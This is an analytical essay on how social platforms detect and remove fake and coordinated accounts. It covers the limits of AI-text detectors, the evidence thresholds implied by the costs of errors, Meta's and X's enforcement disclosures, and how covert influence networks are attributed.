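Much of the coordination that these methods detect is real and harmless. When a singer releases an album, thousands of fans may post the same hashtag and link within minutes. Activists paste text that an organiser sent them. A publisher that owns thirty local newspapers may use one scheduling tool to post the same headline on all their accounts at once. The accounts would match on text, links, timing and probably internet address, and an investigator would be right that one organisation runs them, but wrong to conclude that anyone is pretending to be someone else. Cinus and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that social movements and legitimate organisers coordinate too.

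Better definitions of chance can clear some of these people. Iannucci and colleagues built one that adjusts for how quickly each item spread among all users, so that people who react to a viral post together don't look suspicious. It also removed much of the evidence against real operations. In half of the combinations of operation and behavior they tested, the known operation accounts showed no signal. This was partly because many of the items had only two sharers in the data, which left nothing to compare them with.

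Comparison with ordinary users matters for the same reason. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis of claims that several states had coordinated their operations with one another. The statistical evidence disappeared once the comparison included ordinary accounts.

### Detectors of bots and machine-written text

Bot detectors assess accounts one at a time. Botometer, the best-known academic tool, estimates how likely an account is to be a bot from its profile data, posting behavior, connections and content. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that such methods fail against sophisticated bots that use AI models.

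Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore trained detectors on text alone. They had AI models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and taught the detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. On real Twitter bots, the best detector reached an AUC of about 0.72 for single messages. Averaging the scores of all an account's messages raised the AUC to 0.99, and 20 messages were enough for about 0.97.

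This is the most encouraging result for identifying AI-run accounts by their writing. However, the bots in the test had revealed themselves in their own posts and predate today's models. The researchers expect the detectors to do worse against more advanced bots and say nobody should use the detectors for automated bans. Averaging also removes only errors that vary from one message to the next. If a detector misjudges someone's habitual style, more messages increase its confidence without correcting the error.

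Detector scores also vary more on short posts, because detectors add up small clues word by word. At a quarter of the length, the spread of scores doubles. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at the original length would flag about 12% of the shorter ones, if the average human score stays the same.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) measured how text length affects detection errors in encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. It tested Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models, with a threshold that should wrongly flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words). At that threshold, the detector flagged 29% of human texts that were ten tokens long. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average rate of false flags back to 5%, but the detector then caught few AI texts.

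On ten-token texts, one detector caught 10.5% of AI texts and flagged 5.9% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of less than 2. At 200 tokens, it caught 59% and flagged 6.8%, a ratio of about 9. A flag on a very short reply is therefore almost no evidence that AI wrote it. None of the three detectors caught 80% of AI texts at any length tested, and Janga and Zhan advise against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

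Commercial detectors do considerably better on human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gave GPTZero and Pangram 200 human-written texts, including 50 Reddit posts, and neither flagged any. With samples this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% for all the texts and about 6% for the Reddit posts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low error rates for both tools on essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers lowered the required confidence and counted essays labelled "mixed" as AI use.

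The label matters because many genuine users now write with some help from AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written research abstracts that an AI model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the edited abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Those flags correctly identified AI involvement, but a platform would be wrong to conclude from such a result that a machine runs the account.

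Detectors' accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) found that GPTZero was about 95% accurate on posts from the standard version of GPT-4o but no better than chance on posts from custom-trained versions. Human readers did poorly on both, with 61% and 54% accuracy. A detector's failure to flag a post is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it. Dawkins and colleagues treat AI-text detection as one piece of evidence to combine with details of the account and its network.

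### The Stack Exchange dispute

In 2023, Stack Exchange, which runs Stack Overflow and other question-and-answer sites, had to decide whether a detector's output could justify a suspension. Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, and volunteer moderators enforced the ban, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023).

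On 29 May 2023 Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI use based on detectors, writing style or intuition. Stack Exchange (2023) had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and they wrongly attributed 32% of the posts to AI. When several detectors had to agree, the rate was still about 12%. From then on, the only acceptable evidence was the author's voluntary admission, which included obvious pasted remnants such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. The next day the company publicly asked for a "very strict standard of evidence", which it acknowledged would rule out most of the suspensions issued until then.

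Stack Overflow moderators went on strike in June, arguing that the company had made the ban on AI content unenforceable. One moderator said the site had never used detectors as its main ground for action.

The company's figures support its distrust of detectors. A tool that flags 32% of human posts has a likelihood ratio of at most about 3, even if it catches every AI post. Agreement between several tools raises the maximum to about 8. If a moderator thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a post came from ChatGPT, agreement between the tools could raise that to at most 48%.

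Two of the company's other arguments were weaker. It warned that half of the posts flagged by either of two detectors could be mistakes, but its survey showed only how often detectors flag human posts. The share of flagged posts that are human also depends on how many of the posts under review came from AI, which a survey of old posts can't reveal. The company also calculated that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. It attributed the gap to detectors' bias against non-native speakers. A commenter pointed out that AI use might be more common in some countries, and the company had not measured that.

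The strike ended in negotiations, and in August Stack Exchange replaced the policy. Under the new policy, moderators could act on one "strong" sign of AI use or several "weak" ones, and had to be able to explain their decision if staff asked. The company kept the lists of signs private at the moderators' request, since publishing them would help people avoid detection. This rule matches how likelihood ratios combine, as long as the weak signs are independent. They may not be, since formal phrasing, perfect grammar and a tidy structure may all come from one careful writer.

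### What AI writing changes

AI writing mainly weakens evidence from the text itself. Near-identical posts used to be a good sign that they came from one source, but a model can word every post differently. Clumsy translation and repetitive replies are also less common now. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that larger models, and models that had seen a user's earlier conversations, produced messages that were harder to detect.

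Other evidence is more reliable because it doesn't depend on wording. Someone still has to register the accounts and connect to the platform from somewhere. The accounts have to promote something, so shared links, reposts and common targets remain visible however varied the posts are. AI also adds some new evidence, such as stray fragments of model output in posts and AI companies' records of how customers use their models.

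Most of the remaining evidence is visible only to the platform or an AI company, so outsiders will find it harder to check whether a removal was justified. Text was the evidence they could collect most easily.

### The gatecrasher problem

Legal philosophers disagree about whether even accurate statistics about a group can justify action against one of its members. The standard example is L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 case of the gatecrashers, in which 1,000 people are watching a show, only 300 paid, and the venue issued no tickets. The organiser sues one spectator at random. There is a 70% chance that this person didn't pay, which meets the balance-of-probabilities standard, yet most people feel that a court should not find the spectator liable. The same people may accept the word of a witness who is right only 70% of the time.

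The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats such cases as a key challenge to the view that standards of proof are probabilities. Ross notes in *Recent work on the proof paradox* that they also raise practical questions about DNA evidence, since a DNA match is persuasive because the profile is rare in a population.

One answer is that evidence should depend on what the accused person did. The headcount would have been the same if this spectator had paid, but an honest witness would probably have given a different account. Another is that if the headcount were enough to make every spectator liable, paying for a seat would offer no protection, so people would have less reason to pay.

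Krauss argues in *Statistical Evidence* (2022) that statistical evidence can be enough for liability or even conviction, a conclusion others find unfair. On this view, their sense of unfairness is misleading, because a court that relies on a witness who is right 70% of the time will make just as many mistakes as one that relies on an equally reliable statistic. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, also defends probabilities against the complaint that they create arbitrary cut-offs, since almost any standard of proof has to draw a line.

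Platforms face the gatecrasher problem when they suspend accounts by association. Suppose 100 accounts use one dormitory's internet connection, and investigators who check a sample estimate that 90 of them are fake. If the platform suspends all 100, about 90 of the suspensions will probably be correct. But the only evidence against the ten genuine students is the connection they share, so good behavior can't protect them.

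The case is different if two accounts are used in turn on one phone and share a recovery number. This evidence is also only probable, but it concerns the account holder's own actions and would probably look different if the accounts belonged to strangers. X can use such evidence to apply its rule against accounts that a suspended person "may be operating". Bier's warning about "associated accounts" could also cover the students.

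All automatic detection uses group statistics, as defenders of suspension by association can point out. A score for suspicious posting summarizes how earlier accounts with similar behavior turned out. But users can affect that score by how they behave, while they can't change who else lives in their building. Unlike the court in the gatecrasher case, a platform can also look for more evidence about each account. It could check what each of the 100 dormitory accounts has posted, or ask each holder to pass a challenge, before suspending anyone.

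## Thresholds for automatic action on single accounts

A platform can use evidence to estimate the probability that an account breaks its rules. How high that probability must be to justify removing the account depends on how much harm the platform would do by removing a legitimate account, and how much harm would result from leaving up one that breaks the rules.

Let p be the probability that an account violates the rules, C_FP the cost of removing a genuine account (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of leaving a violating one in place (a false negative). Removal is a mistake only if the account is genuine, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the account violates the rules, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

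(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is relative to a miss. If they are equally bad, the platform should remove any account that is more likely than not to violate the rules. If a wrongful removal is 9 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%.

The formula can also be used to work out how a platform's threshold weighs wrongful removals against missed fakes. Suppose 20 accounts each have a 95% chance of being fake. If the platform removes them all, it will remove about 19 fakes and one genuine user. A platform with a 95% threshold therefore implicitly treats one wrongful removal as being as bad as 19 missed fakes.

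The harm from either kind of error is hard to estimate. A wrongly removed user may lose photographs, contacts or a source of income. Failing to remove an account can also hurt people. In a Reuters report on internal Meta documents, Horwitz (2025) described how hackers took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. About a month after the takeover, a former colleague called to say that he had lost C$40,000 to the scam. By the time Meta took the account offline, at least four other colleagues had lost money too.

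C_FN includes only the harm that removal would prevent. If a spammer can replace a removed account within a minute, removal prevents little of that spammer's harm, so the formula gives a higher threshold.

Researchers have used the same reasoning to tune detection software. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applied the formula to a program that labelled edits as vandalism, treating a wrongful flag as between 1 and 50 times as bad as a miss, which gives thresholds between 50% and 98%. Choosing the threshold by trial on labelled examples led to less total harm than using the formula, presumably because the program's scores were not accurate probabilities. *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (2018) describes a system for a large online provider whose main objective was to keep false positives low, even if that meant catching fewer suspicious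 accounts. Its designers set that objective without explicitly estimating the harm from each kind of error.

The right threshold also depends on how much a false positive harms whoever acts on it. *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud* (2019) presented software that caught about 93% of scam profiles, and 96% of the profiles it flagged were scams. A dating site that acted on every flag would annoy genuine customers, so the study advised sites to have staff review the flags. Someone looking for a partner loses little by skipping one genuine profile and can reasonably use a lower threshold. For users who want fewer false positives, the study suggested combining three classifiers. A simple vote wrongly flagged 4 of nearly 3,000 genuine profiles, and requiring all three to agree wrongly flagged none.

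### Meta's 95% threshold for advertisers

Platforms rarely disclose their thresholds, but Horwitz reported one of Meta's in November 2025. According to the documents he cited, Meta banned advertisers only if its software rated the certainty of fraud at 95% or higher. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win ad auctions, a measure Meta called "penalty bids".

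Meta also blocked a small advertiser only after its systems or staff had flagged it for promoting financial fraud at least eight times, while some bigger spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Part of that difference could be justified, because a firm that runs more ads will collect more mistaken flags. If Meta wrongly flagged 1% of an honest firm's ads, the firm would have 500 strikes after 50,000 ads. But the name "High Value Accounts" suggests that Meta based the allowance on how much an advertiser spent, which should not affect an estimate of guilt.

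In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, Meta also barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit included revenue from harmless ads that the team blocked by mistake. It differed from a certainty threshold because, if the team had reached it, the team would have had to leave the next advertiser alone even at 99% certainty.

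Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said the documents gave "a selective view" and that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In Meta's tests, scam reports fell after the company introduced these bids, and ad revenue fell slightly.

The formula gives a sensible threshold only if C_FN includes the losses of the people who are defrauded. Failing to remove a scam advertiser could be profitable for Meta. One document put revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, while another anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. A company that counted only its own costs would have little reason to remove those advertisers at any level of certainty. Stone denied that Meta acts only when regulators force it to. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state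 to sue Meta over scam ads. Its Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, which cites the Reuters findings.

The 95% threshold applied to advertisers, not to covert networks, which staff investigate as a group. It may not apply to ordinary fake accounts either, since Facebook has said publicly only that it disables those with "a high probability of being fake". Meta loses a paying customer when it bans a genuine advertiser, which presumably raises the threshold. It loses almost nothing by blocking an account that is two minutes old and has no friends, even if a genuine person opened it.

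### Milder measures

X can take several steps before permanent suspension, which it calls its "most severe enforcement action". X's *Our range of enforcement options* lists a temporary read-only mode, in which the holder can read posts and send direct messages to followers but can't post, repost or like. X can also lock an account until its holder verifies ownership with a phone number or email address. X leaves locked accounts out of follower, repost and like counts, so a fake account stops inflating those counts even before X knows that it is fake.

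X can also reduce a post's reach by keeping it out of search results and trends, removing it from timelines or ranking it lower among replies, according to its *California Terms of Service Report*. X may not use these restrictions in the same way against accounts it suspects are fake, because they apply to individual posts and the policies listed in the report are about abuse, hateful conduct, violent content and civic integrity.

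A lower threshold is justified when a measure is reversible and does little harm to genuine users. If a measure does harm c to a genuine user and prevents harm h when the account violates the rules, it is better than doing nothing when the probability p of a violation is greater than c / (c + h). The table uses invented values for harm, measured in units of the harm done by one violating account that the platform leaves alone.

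| Measure | Cost to a genuine user | Share of harm prevented | Threshold if the alternative is doing nothing | Threshold if the next milder measure is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 0.1 | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| Reduced reach | 0.5 | 70% | 42% | 67% |
| Temporary read-only mode | 3 | 90% | 77% | 93% |
| Permanent suspension | 19 | 100% | 95% | 99.4% |

The thresholds in the last column are higher because they count only the additional effects of each measure compared with the next milder one. Suspension prevents 0.1 more units of harm than read-only mode but does 16 more units of harm to a genuine user, so its threshold is 16 / (16 + 0.1), or about 99.4%. A platform with effective milder measures should therefore require more proof before suspending an account than a platform that can only suspend or do nothing.

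This reasoning could partly justify Meta's 95% threshold, since Meta used penalty bids to charge advertisers below it more. The strength of that justification depends on how much harm the higher prices prevented. A scammer who can afford them still reaches victims, and Meta earns more from each ad.

A challenge also produces new evidence. Suppose a platform challenges 1,000 accounts that are each 60% likely to be fake, and that 70% of the fakes fail but only 5% of the genuine users do. Then 420 fakes and 20 genuine users fail, so an account that fails is about 95% likely to be fake. Among those that pass, 180 are fake and 380 are genuine, so the probability falls to about 32%. A single challenge thus separates accounts that the platform could suspend from those it should probably leave alone.

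At the low threshold of 17%, however, about five out of six accounts that the platform challenges are genuine. Most of their owners will lose only a minute, but some can't receive the code or don't see the request in time, and some will give up. If the platform suspends everyone who fails, the challenge is more than a minor inconvenience for these people.

Appeals affect the harm from wrongful suspension in the same way. Suppose a permanent wrongful suspension causes 19 units of harm and one that the platform quickly reverses causes 1. If appeals quickly restored 90% of genuine accounts, the average harm would be 2.8 units, and the threshold for suspending an account rather than doing nothing would fall from 95% to about 74%. A platform can therefore strengthen its case for removing accounts on weaker evidence by improving its appeals process.

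### When software acts alone

According to a transparency report that covers its EU users, X either has a human reviewer check content that its models flag or acts on it automatically "based on the historical accuracy of the model's output". Before launching an automated rule, X has people check each item in a test sample. The rule can go live once they confirm an "acceptable standard of accuracy", for which X gives no number. Afterwards, staff investigate if the volume of actions or the rate of successful complaints changes sharply.

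Meta tests its software in a similar way. According to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), a new tool first logs the actions it would have taken without taking them, and human reviewers then assess its accuracy on current accounts and content. Some of Meta's automation doesn't need a probability. Its rate limits, for instance, cap how quickly an account can post or take other actions, which slows down bots without requiring Meta to identify them.

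These tests are a reasonable basis for automatic action, but past accuracy is an average. A model that was right 98% of the time last month may be right much less often about the accounts it was least sure of. Attackers also change their behaviour once they learn what gets them removed.

Even if attackers change nothing, a score can become misleading when fake accounts become rarer, because the probability it represents depends on the base rate. If a score meant a 95% probability that an account was fake when 5% of accounts were fake, the same score means about 78% when only 1% are. A platform that still removes accounts at that score has lowered its standard of proof without deciding to. By the formula, it now treats a wrongful removal as less than 4 times as bad as missing a fake account, down from 19 times.

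### How accurate removals turn out to be

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and require its software to have more confidence before removing a post. Meta later linked a decline in mistakes in the US to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". It published the precision of its worldwide enforcement for the first time for the third quarter of 2025, reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one in ten removals of content was a mistake.

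By mid-2026 Meta had reached the 91% and 92% mentioned earlier. Instagram had improved more than Facebook, but the series begins after the policy change, so it can't show how much the change helped. Mistakes can also have causes unrelated to any threshold, such as a bug in late 2025 that, according to Meta, briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

Precision isn't enough to infer the threshold. If every removal had to be at least 95% certain and the scores were accurate, precision would be at least 95%, and most removals would exceed that minimum certainty. Facebook's precision is 91%, so either Meta removes some posts on weaker evidence, its scores overstate certainty, or human reviewers make many of the mistakes.

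As a platform raises its threshold, it first stops removing the accounts with the weakest evidence against them. In the earlier example of 1,000 removals, 900 accounts were each 95% likely to be fake and 100 were only 55% likely. If the platform stopped removing the weaker group, it would spare about 45 genuine users and leave about 55 fakes in place. Precision would rise from 91% to 95%. If a wrongful removal is 9 times as bad as a miss, the higher threshold is clearly better, because sparing 45 genuine users does as much good as catching 405 fakes.

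The EU now requires large platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation in a standard format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first of these reports, which cover the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
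| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is almost useless for judging a threshold because it also counts harmless posts that the software correctly left alone, and nearly all posts are harmless. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% even though its software missed almost half of the violating content (a recall of 52%).

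Facebook's high precision and low recall are consistent with a high threshold. Snapchat's figures suggest a lower one, but differences in the two companies' content or methods could explain the gap just as well. Taken literally, YouTube's recall means its software caught fewer than two in every thousand violating items, but the figure probably reflects how YouTube calculated it more than how well YouTube moderates.

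Trujillo and colleagues also found contradictions between these reports and the EU's database of individual moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, although it had apparently made them almost as soon as users posted the content.

### Accounts are a separate matter

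The EU's figures describe software that removes content, but much of Meta's moderation concerns accounts. Trujillo and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the decisions Meta filed in the EU database were about accounts. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary content from Facebook in the EU, but it terminated 106.3 million accounts for violations of "account integrity", which presumably covers most fake accounts. Software terminated about 97% of those accounts.

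Meta did not publish the precision of those terminations. It did publish an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary content on Facebook, the rate was higher in every EU language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The most likely explanation is that the overall rate includes tens of millions of accounts that spammers created in bulk and never tried to recover. If so, these removals lower the overall rate without making a mistake any less likely when the software removes a person's post.

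The account data give only a minimum error rate. In the same six months, Meta restored about 557,000 accounts that it had terminated for account integrity, or about 0.5% of the number it terminated. Holders of fewer than 3% of the terminated accounts appealed, and the rest may include genuine users who gave up as well as fakes. Some of the restored accounts may also have been terminated in an earlier period. These figures are consistent with an error rate of either 1% or 5%.

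At an error rate of 1%, which would sound excellent for a content classifier, Meta would have wrongly terminated more than a million accounts in the EU within six months.

### Wikipedia's scale of certainty

Wikipedia forbids sockpuppetry, in which one person deceptively runs several accounts. When editors suspect it, volunteers called CheckUsers can compare technical data such as internet addresses. They publish how sure they are of a link in standard terms that include "confirmed", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "unrelated". An administrator then decides whether to block the accounts and can also consider how the accounts have been used. A "possible" technical link may therefore be enough if two accounts make the same unusual edits in the same phrasing.

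Reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the decision to act on it lets someone who contests a block see that the technical finding was only "likely" and argue about the rest of the case. Large platforms usually tell suspended users which rule they broke, but not whether the company was 60% or 99% sure.

The scale's terms have no fixed percentages, so two volunteers could use "likely" for quite different probabilities. The scale also depends on people examining cases by hand, while Facebook terminated almost 590,000 accounts a day in the EU under its account integrity rules.

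However, Meta could publish something similar without human reviewers, because its software already estimates how likely a violation is. The company could report how many accounts it removed at 90% to 95% certainty, how many at 95% to 99%, and how many of each it later restored. Attackers would learn little from these totals about which signals gave them away, so the usual argument for secrecy would mostly not apply.

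### Choosing which mistakes to make

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in 2021 that moderation at this scale will always involve mistakes, so the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of mistakes to prefer. On this view, debating one wrongly removed account can be misleading, because a rule that would have spared that user might also have left thousands of scammers in place. Critics who discuss only the one case make that tradeoff without noticing it. The cost formula reflects this, since any threshold between 0% and 100% allows some mistakes of both kinds.

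People who put individual rights first object that someone wrongly removed wants reasons and a hearing, and an average precision of 99% provides neither. The objection is strongest when the evidence is about a group, as with the students who share an internet connection with fake accounts. But a platform can't hold a hearing before each of 100 million removals, and appeals protect only the people who file them. EU law requires platforms both to explain individual decisions and to publish error rates.

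Another difficulty is that platforms measure their own mistakes. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, note that the people who audit a moderation system share its rulebook, training and tools, so if the rulebook is wrong, the audit can miss the mistake. They also point out that EU rules don't define accuracy. A platform may calculate it from successful complaints, and can then improve its score by granting fewer of them. Meta's overturn rate has this weakness, and Meta calls it only an approximate indicator.

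Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare an "error budget" in advance, meaning the share of removals they are willing to get wrong. Anyone could then compare it with the share of removals that the platform reversed. If a platform removes a million items, reverses 47,000 and had promised at most 3% errors, it has missed its target, unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified. Unreported errors can only make the true error rate higher, so the test can show that a platform missed its target even if most wronged users never complain, but passing it doesn't show that the platform met its target.

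EU rules require platforms to report their error rate but not to commit to one beforehand. If Meta had promised that at most 0.1% of its account terminations would be mistakes, the 557,000 restored accounts would suggest that it had broken the promise, provided that most of them came from the same group of terminations and that Meta restored them because the terminations were mistakes. If it had promised at most 5%, the same figure would not show whether it had kept the promise.

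## The proof behind published network takedowns

Meta publishes error rates for its enforcement in general but not for the networks its investigators remove by hand. The best public evidence of how sure those investigators have to be is Meta's own account of each case. Its August 2026 report describes twelve covert networks in enough detail to compare them.

### Meta's twelve networks

The sizes below count accounts, Pages and groups together.

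| Origin and target | Size | Grounds | How Meta found it | Who was behind it, in Meta's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, aimed at the EU and Ukraine | 21 | Fake accounts promoted sham news brands | Watching for the return of operators it had removed before | "linked to SDA actors" |
| Russia, aimed at Armenia | 51 | Invented local media brands and personas | Not stated | "attributed to ANO Dialog" |
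| Russia, aimed at Moldova, the US, Ukraine and Africa | 144 | A fictitious institute ran slanted polls and advertised the results | Not stated | "Coordinated by ANO Dialog" with a Russian PR firm |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and seven African countries | 38 | Fake profiles, some apparently from account farms, ran Pages posing as local | Not stated | "foreign freelancers, likely working on behalf of Russian individuals" |
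| Israel, aimed at eight countries | 1,263 | Pages posed as local groups, and automated fake accounts commented on them | Investigation of suspected networks in the region | "links to individuals based in Israel", "likely" working for several clients |
| Iran, aimed at five African countries | 48 | Invented nurses, researchers and activists used photos of local people | Not stated | "links to actors in Iran" |
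| Russia, aimed at Hungary | 10 | Pages posed as Hungarian and Ukrainian media | Meta's own investigation | "links to individuals in Russia" |
| Russia, aimed mainly at France | 24 | An invented think tank had AI-generated staff | Information from OpenAI | "links to actors in Russia" |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at ten countries | 88 | Fake journalists backed sham news sites | Not stated | "links to a Ukrainian expat in Bulgaria" |
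| Russia, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 41 | Fake and hijacked accounts ran Pages posing as local organisations | Not stated | "attributed this activity to Russian individuals" |
| Iran, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 118 | Fake accounts ran sham Azerbaijani news outlets | Not stated | "links to Azerbaijani individuals in Iran" |
| Iran, aimed at the US | 35 | Invented Americans ran political meme accounts | Internal investigation | "links to actors in Iran" |

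All the grounds for removal concern false identity. The accounts falsely claimed to be nurses, journalists and research institutes, and their operators used them together. Meta could establish this without knowing who the operators were, which fits its written rule for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB).

Outsiders could check much of this, such as whether a think tank's experts exist, but they can't check how Meta knows that one team ran the accounts. Meta mentions a few signs of common control. For example, the operators of the Hungarian network renamed several dormant Pages at the same time just before their campaign, and the group in France and Spain used the same advertising material as other known Russian operations. Meta doesn't publish device or login records, which are probably its best evidence.

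Concealment makes the evidence harder to judge. The Iranian operators who targeted Africa used proxy servers and "clean devices" so that few technical links would connect their accounts. Under Meta's policy, such efforts help to establish CIB. But strangers' accounts also lack technical links, so an investigator who treated missing links as a sign of concealment could conclude that almost any group of accounts was a network. Meta must have had some other reason to connect these accounts, but it didn't publish it.

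The amount of further evidence needed also depends on how an investigation began, because accounts connected to a contractor that Meta has already caught are much more likely to be fake than accounts in general. Meta doesn't explain how it found seven of the twelve networks, so readers can't tell how much more evidence it needed in those cases.

### How far the attributions go

Meta's statements about who was behind the networks vary more than its grounds for removing them. The vaguest give only the country where the people were, so "links to actors in Iran" could refer to a ministry, a marketing firm or a few volunteers. Others describe a person, like the Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, or a working relationship, like that of the freelancers who were "likely" acting for Russians.

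Meta names an organisation in only three cases, and in each it could build on earlier work. In 2022 it publicly tied the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian IT and public relations company, to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign. The US Department of Justice had linked ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019, to the same campaign. Meta added that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor and used similar tricks to redirect web links. Investigators would have no such record for a new operator. Even with the earlier evidence, Meta calls ANO Dialog "state-linked" and doesn't claim that the Russian government ordered either of its networks.

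Meta also doesn't define its terms. It doesn't explain whether "links to" is weaker than "attributed to", or how sure it must be to write "likely". Wikipedia's CheckUsers, by contrast, have a published scale of certainty.

Meta's totals leave out these qualifications. Since it began reporting networks, it has counted 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. These totals are by geographic source, which doesn't always show who was in charge. A strict count by origin would assign the freelancers' network to France and Spain, even though Meta thinks the freelancers were probably working for Russians.

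### Removing accounts before knowing who runs them

On 31 July 2018, Facebook explicitly separated removing accounts from identifying who ran them. It removed 8 Pages, 17 profiles and 7 Instagram accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior, and said it still had no firm evidence of who was behind them. More than 290,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Pages.

Some evidence pointed to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that had run fake American accounts around the 2016 election. One of the agency's known accounts had been an administrator of one of the Pages, but only for seven minutes. Another had shared one of that Page's events. The agency's earlier accounts had sometimes connected from Russian internet addresses, but Facebook found no such addresses this time. The operators had used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and had paid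 third parties to buy their ads.

This evidence was enough to show that the accounts were false and connected, but not who ran them. A seven-minute overlap could mean that the agency controlled the Page, that it had sold or lent an account, or that someone had made a mistake. Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, said at the time that the company's technical evidence was too weak to attribute the accounts confidently.

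By the cost formula, attribution should need stronger proof than removal. A platform can restore an account it removed by mistake, but it can't easily take back a public accusation against a government or a company. Attribution also prevents less harm, because the platform has already removed the network by the time it names anyone.

One argument for naming suspects earlier is that other governments can respond to a foreign operation only if they know where it came from, and a platform that stays silent leaves other people to guess. On the day of the 2018 announcement, Senator Mark Warner said he was fairly confident Russia was involved. Facebook published the evidence on both sides, which at least let readers see how weak the link was.

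The removals also affected genuine users, and proof that a Page's operator is false doesn't show that the people who join its activities are false too. One of the false Pages had created an event for a protest in Washington, and five legitimate Pages had agreed to co-host it. Facebook disabled the event and contacted the administrators of the five legitimate Pages.

### X's 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts

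On 27 August 2026 X announced that its safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Around 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that X said "could manipulate a legitimate debate". The posts covered electricity prices and strain on the grid, and included cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. X published some screenshots.

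X left out most of what a reader would need to judge the claim. It named no accounts or operator and gave no evidence for the Chinese link. Zhang (2026) noted in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* that X also didn't explain what the other 199,800 or so accounts were doing. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether X would suspend the farm, and that X didn't respond to a request for comment. The Axios headline also stated as fact what X had only suspected.

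Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, managed to check part of the announcement. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he used a Clemson tool that keeps data from suspended X accounts to search for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and concluded that no real people had seen the posts.

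This is good evidence about those accounts but weaker evidence about the rest. The 59 are under a third of the 200, and they all came from one hashtag, so the others could have done better. Still, X presumably chose screenshots that supported its case. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* described the accounts as posting to "thousands of followers", which is hard to reconcile with Linvill's findings.

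In Linvill's data, each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, so X had apparently judged the accounts to be breaking its rules months before it publicly called them Chinese. It could suspend them in January without knowing what country they were in.

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) explains why the Chinese label could be right and still reveal little. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed networks that platforms had removed. Internet addresses, login patterns and devices may give a platform good reason to believe a network operates from China, but they don't always show who runs it, whether the Chinese government directs it or what it is meant to achieve.

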